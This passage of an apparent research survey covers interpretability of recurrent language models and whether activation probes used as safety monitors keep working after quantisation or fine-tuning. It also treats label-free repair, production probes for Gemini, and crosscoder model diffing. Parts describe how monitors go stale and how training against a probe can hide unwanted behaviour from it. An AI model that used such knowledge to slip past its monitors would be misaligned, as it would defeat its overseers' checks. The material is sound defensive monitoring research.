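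This made it unclear where to edit a fact. A method called ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward module as a lookup table. If $k$ is the vector that the matrix receives for "Emmanuel Macron", ROME finds an output $v$ that makes the model generate text calling him the president of England. It then adds a matrix $\Delta$ of rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have, so that $(W+\Delta)k \approx v$.

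Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on the three large matrices in each Mamba layer. Edits to any of the three could succeed in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the matrix that writes to the residual stream worked best. They scored 2,000 edits by whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether the edit still worked when the prompt was rephrased, and whether related facts stayed the same. A successful edit doesn't establish that the fact was stored in that matrix, since earlier work on transformers found that the best places to edit are often not the ones that patching identifies.

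Sharma and colleagues could only approximate a third method in Mamba, cutting the link between two tokens. In a transformer, an experimenter can do this by setting one attention weight to zero. Mamba's state merges information from all earlier tokens, and the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. Sharma and colleagues could stop a token from passing information to all later tokens by replacing its input with an average, but they couldn't block the information from only one later token. They therefore couldn't test, as researchers have in transformers, whether the last token of the prompt has a special role in retrieving the fact.

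Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how a smaller Mamba with 48 layers identifies who receives a gift. In one prompt, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to the office, and the last sentence breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is Lucas, the name that appears only once. Several experiments pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck. When the researchers blocked task-relevant information from passing between tokens in every layer, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%, layer 39 was always the first they had to restore.

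The convolution in that layer shifts each name forward by one token before it enters the state, so editing the state's input at the name itself, as one would in a transformer, would miss the name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso instead worked one token later, where they subtracted the average activation for one name and added the average for another. In more than 95% of cases, the model then preferred the answer that fitted the new name. The name's direction also depends on its role in the sentence. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time.

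### Reading and steering the state

These experiments access the state only through its inputs and outputs. Paulo and colleagues also steered the state directly, using the mean difference between states instead of between residual activations. State vectors changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV, and combining state and residual vectors usually worked slightly better than using either alone. The combined effect was always less than the sum of their separate effects. This is expected because a vector added to the residual stream also changes what later layers write to their states.

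A practical advantage of state steering is that the vector can be added just once. Paulo and colleagues added it right before the response, and the state carried it forward, whereas they normally added a residual vector at every token as the model wrote. With a vector made from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV told a story in French about a dog. This is a selected example and doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

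In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) examine whether the recurrent state also contains information that residual-stream tools miss. They extended the Jacobian lens from the residual stream to the state. This lens finds the direction that most raises each word's score on average. The residual-stream and state versions both translate activations into the final layer's coordinates, so an experimenter can add their outputs.

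Wang and Reid tested whether the lenses could find a concept that a prompt implies but never names. For example, Mamba-2 has to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", and the hidden concept is Seattle. For each prompt, they took the concept's best rank among all words at any layer and converted the ranks to a score between 0 (never in the top 100) and 1 (always first). The table gives the results for Mamba-2. The last column is a control in which they scrambled the recurrent state's coordinates before combining it with the residual stream.

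| Task | Residual, Jacobian lens | Residual, best of three lenses | State | Residual and state | Residual and scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
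| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

The state revealed more than the residual stream on every task, even compared with the best of the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses. Combining the two helped less than it first appears, because adding a scrambled state also beat the residual Jacobian lens on four of the six tasks. The last column, which uses the scrambled state, is therefore the fairer baseline, and on poetry the real state barely improved on it. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, the state beat the residual Jacobian lens on four or five tasks.

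Information can appear in the residual stream even when the state scores higher. In the Space Needle example, both lenses found Seattle at the end of "Needle". The state lens kept it in first place until the end of the prompt. The residual lens lost it while the model read "its northern border", then found it again at the last token. An auditor who read the residual stream at every token would have found Seattle, but one who sampled only a few tokens might have missed it. On another prompt, a question about birthstones, the residual lens found the month of May near the end, but May never entered the state lens's top 100.

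Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words each lens could recover. The state lenses recovered an average of 5.9 to 7.5 words in the three Mamba models tested this way, while the residual lens recovered 2.1 in Pythia. This isn't a fair comparison of memory, because Pythia can look up earlier words in its attention store, which the lens doesn't read. The count also depends on how many layers the lens covers. For Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when Wang and Reid extended the state lens from a subset of layers to 63 of the 64.

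### Editing the stream, the state or both

To test whether the models use these directions, Wang and Reid tried to replace one concept with another. Let $a$ and $b$ be the unit lens directions for "Canada" and "Brazil". Their edit changes an activation or state $x$ to

$$x + |x \cdot a|\,(b-a).$$

The absolute value matters because the projection $x \cdot a$ can be negative. An earlier rule uses the projection itself, so if it is −2, the edit adds $-2(b-a)$ and pushes the model away from Brazil. When applied to Mamba-2's state, the new rule brought the intended word into the model's five most likely answers in 258 of 335 trials, and the earlier rule never did. The two rules also produce edits of different sizes, so the sign may not explain the whole difference. An auditor who tried only the earlier rule could have concluded that the model doesn't use the state.

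The table shows the results of the new rule on two tests. In the first, the model answers a request such as "Name a country", and the edit succeeds if the intended word enters the top five. In the second, the model has to use the new concept. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the answer should be "Isaac".

| Model | Word in top five: residual | State | Both | Correct use, out of 90: residual | State | Both |
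|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 93% | 65% | 96% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 87% | 77% | 99% | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 98% | 91% | 93% | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97% | 79% | 100% | 16 | 5 | 1 |

Editing the state alone was enough to make the models produce a chosen word, while random state edits of the same size succeeded in at most 3% of trials. But the models rarely used the new concept correctly, and often just output it, answering "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave 16 correct answers and adding the residual edit reduced this to none, so combining two edits that each make a word more likely can interfere with reasoning that depends on that word.

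Nemotron 3.5 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and runs only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. Information can persist in its residual stream, its state and its attention store, but Wang and Reid did not read the attention store. They edited the state in only 12 layers but the residual stream in 27, which may explain why the state edit was weaker.

In another test, intervening on Nemotron's state worked much better than intervening on its residual stream. Wang and Reid inserted a concept and asked the model which word it had detected, supplying the start of the answer so that the model only had to name the word. Nemotron named it in 93 of 99 trials when they inserted it in the state, and in none when they inserted it in the residual stream. State insertion succeeded in 49 of 101 trials in Mamba-3 but only 4 of 99 in Mamba-2, so having a Mamba-2 state doesn't by itself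 explain Nemotron's result.

### What a rebuilt tool shows about shared representations

Mean-difference steering, probes, the tuned lens and patching whole residual vectors worked on recurrent models without modification, because they depend only on each layer adding a vector to a running total. Editing facts and swapping names had to be done at a different place in the model, and cutting links between tokens required a coarser intervention. Reading or steering the recurrent state required new tools, although the mean difference and the Jacobian lens could supply the directions.

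These results could hold even if recurrent models represent concepts differently from transformers. Paulo and colleagues' probes had similar AUCs on Mamba and BTLM, but they trained separate probes for each model, so the directions may be unrelated. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any model that reads from left to right will process a subject at its last token, because it can't recognise the subject earlier. If so, two models could recall facts at the same place in a sentence using entirely different internal vectors.

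*Towards Universality* (2024) compares the representations more directly. It matched the latents of dictionaries trained on a Mamba model and a transformer, using a measure designed to isolate the effect of architecture, and found most of them quite similar. It also found that both models continue repeated sequences with a similar algorithm, except that Mamba writes a token's information to the state one position later. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift in layer 39. But dictionaries capture only some of a model's features, and rare ones may differ more between architectures.

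A stronger test would be to transfer a particular vector, such as a truthfulness probe, between Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, which both have a width of 2,560 and were trained on the Pile. An experimenter could fit an affine map between their residual streams on ordinary text and use it to carry the probe across. If the probe worked with this map but failed with one fitted on shuffled pairs, that would imply that the two models represent truthfulness in corresponding ways. In the nearest existing result, Ognev and colleagues added Qwen3.5-2B, which uses mostly non-standard attention, to a frozen dictionary, but they had to train a new encoder and decoder for it.

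## Maintaining probes when a deployed model is updated

A probe that monitors a deployed model has to keep working when the developer changes that model. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run and fine-tune them for new uses, often without changing the probe. An unchanged probe's *staleness* is the accuracy it loses through such an update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured staleness for many kinds of update and found that compression rarely damaged a probe but fine-tuning often did.

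### Which updates make a probe stale

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect four properties of a prompt. The probes used the activation of the last token in the chat-formatted prompt, at six layers between 4 and 24. For each property and layer, Duan trained five probes on different random subsets of the examples, then tested them unchanged after each of twelve model updates. Three updates were available only for Qwen, so Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe.

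Five of the updates were forms of quantisation. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a square matrix of width 3,584, LoRA at Duan's rank of 16 trains about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Duan trained three such adapters, one each for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information from text. Duan ran each once as a separate adapter and once merged into the weights as $W + BA$. The last update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

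| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
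| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Even 4-bit rounding did little harm to these probes. This may not be true of dictionaries, since Duan found in earlier work that compression can damage a dictionary's latents while the model's perplexity stays stable.

The 2,520 results are far from independent. A merged adapter computes the same function as a separate one apart from rounding, and the two produced large drops in almost exactly the same cases. The five probes for each property and layer also share most of their training examples. The fine-tuning results therefore rest on four kinds of training applied to two small open models, all by one author. Duan did repeat the safety adapter's training with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the drops.

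Duan concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging, but the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters with different purposes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained both kinds of adapter on the same refusal data and found no consistent difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUC fell by 0.048 to 0.058 with QLoRA and by 0.051 to 0.081 with LoRA.

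### Which probes fail

The privacy probe detects personal information in a text. The harmfulness probe uses human-readable categories of harmful and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The high-stakes probe separates artificial prompts that Duan wrote from matched templates, so its results are weak evidence about real conversations. The refusal-compliance probe separates the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest. The table combines all twelve updates.

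| Probe | Median AUC before update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the privacy probes must have had large drops in at least 82% of the fine-tuned cases. Duan suggests that this is partly because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on personal information. That can't be the main reason, because even if every privacy probe had a large drop under those two updates, about three quarters must also have had one under the other five. Duan also suggests, but did not test, that a narrow property such as the presence of a phone number lies along directions where activations vary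 little, and that fine-tuning can easily displace these directions.

Measuring the drop in AUC exaggerates the differences between probes. If an update removes a fifth of the separation $d'$ between the two classes, then under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the AUC of a probe at 0.848 falls by 0.053, which counts as a large drop, while that of a probe at 0.993 falls by only 0.018. Converting the table's medians to $d'$ roughly corrects for this. The privacy probes keep about 69% of their separation and the other three groups keep 88% to 92%, so the privacy probes are still the most fragile, but the other three groups hardly differ.

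AUC also understates the damage to a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the median loss of recall was 10 percentage points for the harmfulness probes and 12 for the high-stakes probes.

### Repairing a probe without labels

A probe can go stale because fine-tuning erased the information or because it moved the information to other directions. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. For example, if a probe's AUC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75, recovering 98% of the loss would bring it back to about 0.848. The information was therefore still there in the typical case, although the update may have erased it in a few cases.

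Training a new probe requires labels. Duan's repair instead uses mapped transfer between the two versions of the model:

1. Run the old and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts, and record both activations at the probe's layer. These prompts must not include the ones used to test the probe.
2. Fit a map $N$ that predicts the old model's activation $h$ from the updated model's activation $h'$, so that $h \approx Nh'$.
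3. For each new prompt, apply $N$ to the updated activation and give the result to the old probe.

Mapping the updated model's activations back to the old model's space with $N$ and then applying the old probe $w$ is equivalent to using a linear probe with weights $N^\top w$ on the updated model. The same map works for every probe at that layer. It can be estimated from pairs of old and updated activations on the same prompts, without labels for which prompts are harmful. As in transfers between different models, the activations on these prompts must vary along the direction that the probe uses.

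Duan tested the repair on 216 cases from three updates. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired it in the other 111 (51 privacy, 27 harmfulness, 24 high-stakes and 9 refusal-compliance). Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the result depended on matching each prompt's two activations.

A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or returned to an AUC above 0.70. This was a low standard, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 could pass at 0.71. The actual recoveries were much better. With the best label-free maps, privacy probes reached AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861 (0.855 before the update), and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958 (0.951 before). These figures don't show whether the old alarm threshold still works.

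Realignment may succeed even if fine-tuning did more than rotate the old representation. The map learns to predict the old activation from any information in the new one, so it could reconstruct the harm score from other signals that correlate with it. This is a problem for a monitor only if those signals stop correlating with harm on new kinds of prompt.

Realignment may also save less labelling than it seems to. All four of Duan's probes use labels that describe the prompt, which stay the same when the model changes. A developer who kept the original training set can therefore run it through the updated model and fit a new probe without relabelling. Realignment is more useful when that set is unavailable, or when the labels describe the model's own behaviour and would have to be collected again.

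### Predicting failures before testing

Testing every probe after every update takes work, so Duan tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. This information included the type and purpose of the update, the probe's layer and original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two classes' average activations.

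A lookup table can capture much of the pattern. For example, it can predict a probe's drop in AUC from the average drop of other probes for the same layer and property. Duan compared eight such tables with learned predictors, mostly ensembles of decision trees. Each test held out one update, property, family of updates or model and measured how well each method ranked the held-out probes by their drop in AUC.

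| Left out of the predictor's training | Best table, rank correlation | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

Duan decided beforehand to count a gain of 0.05 as an improvement, and the predictor's gain on a new model was smaller than that. The study had two models, so the predictor had to be trained on one and tested on the other. The first row applies to a developer who has already tested several updates of a model, but for one who has just adopted a new model, the predictor is little better than a table.

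The gains for new updates and families may be overstated. When Duan left out an adapter's merged version, the training data still contained the separate version, which behaves almost identically. A learned predictor could link the two by their shared purpose, while a table with no entry for the merged version had to use broader averages. Leaving out both versions would be a fairer test.

The ranking could still help a developer decide which cases to check first. By checking the 30% with the highest predicted risk, Duan found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than with the comparison methods.

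### Why distillation seemed to do less harm

Tsatsos found almost no loss when probes moved from base models to models fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. It seems odd that a small adapter did more damage in Duan's study, but part of the explanation is that the two studies mostly tested different properties. Tsatsos trained probes only on XSTest, and Duan's most stable probe, the refusal-compliance probe, also used XSTest. Duan's privacy and harmfulness probes failed most often, and Tsatsos tested no equivalent probes.

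Bakker and Louizos show that the task can't be the whole explanation. They followed Duan's procedure with XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but used only 256 or 512 examples to fine-tune the models to refuse. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by an average of 0.080 to 0.098 on the smaller model and 0.048 to 0.081 on the larger one. Quantisation lowered it by at most 0.003 on the larger model and by 0.023 to 0.036 on the smaller one, mostly because of one layer. In this independent but partial replication, fine-tuning did more damage than quantisation, as Duan found, but the results contradict the finding that XSTest probes are stable. They also show that the number of training examples is a poor guide to the damage.

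The choice of tokens could explain some of the difference. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt. Fine-tuning that changes how a model answers might affect the token Duan used more, which would fit Laubrock's finding that post-training acted mainly at positions after the text. In a check on 12 cases, Duan found that probes on the response lost more AUC than probes on the prompt (0.082 versus 0.030). But neither Duan nor Tsatsos compared the two ways of reading a prompt on the same updated model, so this explanation is untested.

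Layer choice is a less likely cause, although Tsatsos selected layers that worked well on the base model and Duan used the same six layers throughout. Duan's adapters damaged probes at most depths, and Tsatsos got similar results with one fixed layer for each model family, where distillation changed AUC by −0.013 to +0.011. Those fixed layers were the medians of the selected ones, so this check doesn't cover badly chosen layers.

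The type of training differed too. An adapter trained on refusals might mainly change the activations that a safety probe uses, while one trained on reasoning samples might mostly change others. Duan's general-instruction adapter would be the closest match to the chat tuning in Tsatsos's study, but the reported rates combine its results with those of the two specialised adapters.

Finally, the successors in Tsatsos's study separated unsafe prompts more clearly than their base models did, which could hide some of the loss from using an outdated direction. Duan started from chat models whose XSTest probes already had an AUC of about 0.99, leaving almost no room for improvement. Testing Duan's four properties on both distilled models and adapters, with both ways of reading tokens, would show which of these differences matter.

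### Refusal as a probe and as an intervention

Despite its name, the refusal-compliance probe doesn't predict whether the model will refuse, because its labels mark prompts as safe or unsafe. A model can represent that distinction in the same way after retraining while changing how it responds. The probe's stability is therefore not direct evidence for Duan's conclusion that a monitor can remain accurate after the behaviour it monitors is retrained. It also needn't conflict with the result of Du and colleagues, in which a base model's refusal direction recovered only 8% of the native effect on Llama's chat version.

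The updates also differ in that Duan's models were chat models both before and after, so they already had a mechanism for refusing. The closer comparison is Tülu's refusal direction, which worked almost as well on Llama's chat version as that model's own direction. A refusal direction might therefore still work well after Duan's updates, but Duan did not test steering. The result could depend on the kind of training, since Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which different post-training methods produced different refusal mechanisms.

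### Probes that measure angles to reference prompts

Bakker and Louizos designed a probe that may need no repair. They choose several hundred prompts as *anchors* and describe a new prompt $x$ by the angle between its activation and that of each anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x) \cdot h(a_i)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_i)\|}.$$

An ordinary linear probe then takes the angles as inputs. In the main version, $h$ is the concatenation of activations from several layers. The table gives the range of average changes in AUC for XSTest probes.

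| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers joined | Anchored, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, quantised | −0.023 to −0.036 | −0.003 | −0.023 to −0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, quantised | −0.002 to −0.003 | −0.001 to +0.001 | −0.002 to −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.040 to −0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.001 to −0.012 | −0.065 to −0.130 |

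The six-layer version is clearly more robust, but the anchors may not be the reason. If an update rotated every activation, recomputing the anchors on the updated model would leave all the angles unchanged. But Bakker and Louizos got these results with the old anchor activations, and recomputing them often made the six-layer probe worse. With a single layer, anchored probes lost more performance than ordinary ones on the fine-tuned 7B model. The advantage could come from joining the layers, and training an ordinary probe on the same six layers would test this.

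Anchors also allow a probe to move between unrelated models, because angles to the same prompts can be computed in each model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width, but ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance on the main tasks. Anchored probes kept an average of 85% of the above-chance AUC when predicting whether a model's answer was unsafe, and 88% when predicting whether its solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. These averages use a source probe selected by its performance on other labelled models, without labels from the target.

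Transfer was less reliable for model families outside the original pool. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUC of 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. An anchored probe can therefore fail on a replacement model that still contains the information, and only labelled tests on the replacement would reveal the failure.

### Probes in production

In production, the inputs change as well as the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a few harmful tokens hardly affected the average.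 A probe that took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights, missed 3%.

Realigning activations after a model update wouldn't fix this problem, because the old probe failed on long prompts even with its original model. A developer therefore needs to test an updated monitor on the range of inputs users send, as well as on the original test set.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,175 examples, so a developer with a similar stored dataset could refit the probes after each update. Much of the remaining work would be choosing thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and an update that shifted all the scores would upset that balance.

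They also combined the probe with a language model that checks cases where the probe is uncertain. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. This arrangement could catch some of a stale probe's mistakes, but not those it makes with high confidence, because these never reach the language model. A sudden change in the share of uncertain cases after an update would be a simple warning sign that needs no labels.

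A probe is harder to keep up to date when a developer also uses it to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes how a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. The researchers therefore also tested probes refitted after every model update. Label-free realignment worked for Duan's adapters, which changed the probes' directions only as a side effect, but it may not work for models trained to lower a probe's score.

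## The cost of auditing a new release with old tools, and what they miss

Checking an old tool after a model update makes sense only if it costs less than building a new one. Most of the cost of a new probe comes from the labels. For a new dictionary, it comes from collecting activations, training the dictionary and describing its latents, each of which can be very expensive.

### What a dictionary suite costs

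*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a suite of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Producing the suite took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind (2025) stored roughly five times as much data, about 110 petabytes, for the successor suite, Gemma Scope 2.

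Training a single dictionary takes far less compute. One with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight Google TPUv3 chips, so a run over 8 billion tokens would last about 24 hours. The activations for that run, from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again. An updated model produces different activations, so rebuilding a dictionary for it requires computing them again.

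Smaller projects report their compute in GPU-hours. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100 hours to train a dictionary on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, and 352 for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The second took about three times as long even though the models are about the same size and the training text was the same, so one project's figure is only a rough guide to another's. At the low end, Wang and colleagues trained 36 dictionaries per model for *DLM-Scope* on 150 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens for each dictionary in Gemma Scope.

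The final training run may be a small part of the work of rebuilding a dictionary for a new release. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. Training one took about three hours on a single H200 GPU, but all the runs and trials of different settings for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours. Collecting activations for one evaluation took another 75 hours, and a different evaluation needed 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge. If the same settings work for the next release, most of the 300 hours can be avoided, but the evaluations still have to be repeated.

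Describing every latent in a large set of dictionaries also takes many language-model calls. With 16,384 latents at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, there are about 688,000 to describe. Even one call per latent would be roughly ten times as many calls as in the transcoder study.

These costs may explain why developers don't always train a suite for every version of a model. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen models with 544 dictionaries, but for six of the seven it uses only the base version. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people deploy. But these dictionaries were trained on educational web pages, not conversations, so they correct for the change of model but not the change of text, which caused most of the loss in Galichin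 and colleagues' tests.

### Four options in order of cost

An auditor with an old tool and a new release has four options. The table lists them from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Option | Labels | Activations needed | Training | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the old tool and reuse it | Test set | Test prompts | None | Spot checks |
| Fit a map | Test set | Thousands of prompts, on both models | One regression | Spot checks |
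| Fine-tune the old dictionary | Test set | Millions of tokens | Short run | Latents that changed |
| Rebuild | Test set, and a training set for a probe | Up to billions of tokens for a dictionary | Full run | All latents |

These options can differ greatly in how much data they need. Armstrong and colleagues fitted their general map on 5,400 prompts, using one activation per prompt. At a width of 3,584, those activations take up about 77 megabytes per model, compared with 100 tebibytes for the Gemma Scope run. Fine-tuning Mistral's base dictionary for its chat version took less than 1% of the tokens of a full run.

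Fitting a map also requires the old model, or at least its stored activations on the fitting prompts. A developer who plans to retire a model can save a few thousand of these activations to fit a map later.

If a developer still has a probe's training prompts, and the prompts' labels don't depend on the model, rebuilding the probe takes as little work as fitting a map.

### A worked comparison over five releases

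Suppose a developer builds a tool for one model and then audits five later releases. Let $B$ be the cost of the first build, $n$ the number of releases, $c$ the cost of checking the tool on each, $p$ the probability that it has failed, and $r$ the cost of repair. The expected total is

$$B + n\,(c + p\,r).$$

All the numbers in this table are invented. The rebuild cost includes testing the new tool.

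| Tool | First build | Check | Probability of failure | Repair | Rebuild | Total with reuse | Total with a rebuild every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1,000 | 20 | 0.3 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 6,000 |
| Probe, labels must be collected again | 100 | 15 | 0.4 | 20 | 100 | 215 | 600 |
| Probe, labels stored | 100 | 15 | 0.4 | 20 | 20 | 215 | 200 |

Reusing a dictionary saves most of the cost of building a new one, but a probe with stored labels is slightly cheaper to rebuild than to reuse. Most of the cost of rebuilding the probe is the test, which the developer has to run either way. Checking the old probe first costs 15 and saves only 5 if the probe passes.

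In general, rebuilding is cheaper when its cost $R$ is less than $c + pr$. If a rebuild is also the only possible repair, so that $r = R$, it is cheaper to rebuild straight away when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{R}.$$

With stored labels, refitting a probe without checking it first is worthwhile when its probability of failure is above 25%. In Duan's tests, 43% of probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with at most 3.3% after any kind of quantisation. A developer with these costs and failure rates should therefore refit probes after every fine-tune, but just check them after quantisation.

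The formula uses the same probability of failure for every release. If nobody adjusts the tool, that probability should rise with each release, because changes can accumulate, as they did for the original dictionary over five generations of Pythia.

It also assumes that the check finds every failure. Suppose it misses a share $m$ of them, and each miss causes damage that costs $L$. The total becomes

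$$B + n\,[\,c + p(1-m)\,r + p\,m\,L\,].$$

If the dictionary's check misses one failure in five and each miss costs 20,000, the total cost of reuse rises from 1,250 to 7,220. Rebuilding every time is then cheaper, at 6,000, provided that the new dictionary has no failures. But if spending 40 on each check instead of 20 reduces the misses to one failure in ten, reuse is cheaper than rebuilding, at 4,335.

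### Questions that an old tool does not ask

Checking an old tool on a new release shows only whether the tool still does its original job. Suppose the new release has learned to put chocolate in every recipe. A harmfulness probe may be as accurate as ever, but its scores won't reveal the new behavior. Rebuilding the probe doesn't help, because its training examples are still labeled only for harm.

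An old dictionary covers many more concepts, but it has no latent for a concept introduced in later training. It may leave the concept out of its reconstruction or represent it with old latents whose labels refer to something else. Either problem may not show up in explained variance, which hardly falls when a dictionary drops a small component. A new or fine-tuned dictionary can learn a latent for the concept, but someone still has to find it among thousands of others.

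*Model diffing* searches for whatever differs between two models, so the auditor doesn't have to name the concept in advance.

### One dictionary over two models

Like SharedSAE, a *crosscoder* has one list of latents and a separate encoder and decoder for each of two models. For each piece of text, the crosscoder averages the two models' scores for every latent, keeps the highest, and uses those latents to reconstruct both activations. A latent $i$ therefore has one decoder vector in model A and another in model B, and their relative length indicates which model it belongs to:

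$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

An $R$ near 0.5 means the latent is shared, and an $R$ near 1 means it matters only in A. But training favours shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more. In a crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average $R$ of 0.89. Their decoder vectors in Qwen were still about an eighth as long as in Llama.

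Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by reserving some latents for each model. A latent reserved for Llama has a decoder vector of exactly zero in Qwen, so the training objective doesn't push it to become shared. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of matched tokens from the middle layers of the same two models.

One of the latents reserved for Qwen represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the latent made Qwen answer with propaganda, and suppressing the latent made the answer more truthful. A latent reserved for Llama made that model assert American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder found only a broad version of the Chinese latent. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a latent that controls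 refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can discover unknown behaviours, because Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't know about that one beforehand. Earlier work had led them to expect the political differences. They picked these examples from a much larger set, and report that most of the reserved latents don't match any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data with known differences, reserving latents recovered more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms.

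Results also vary between training runs. With three random seeds, the main Chinese latent appeared every time, while the American one and several narrower Chinese ones each appeared in two of the three runs. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder could easily miss a real difference.

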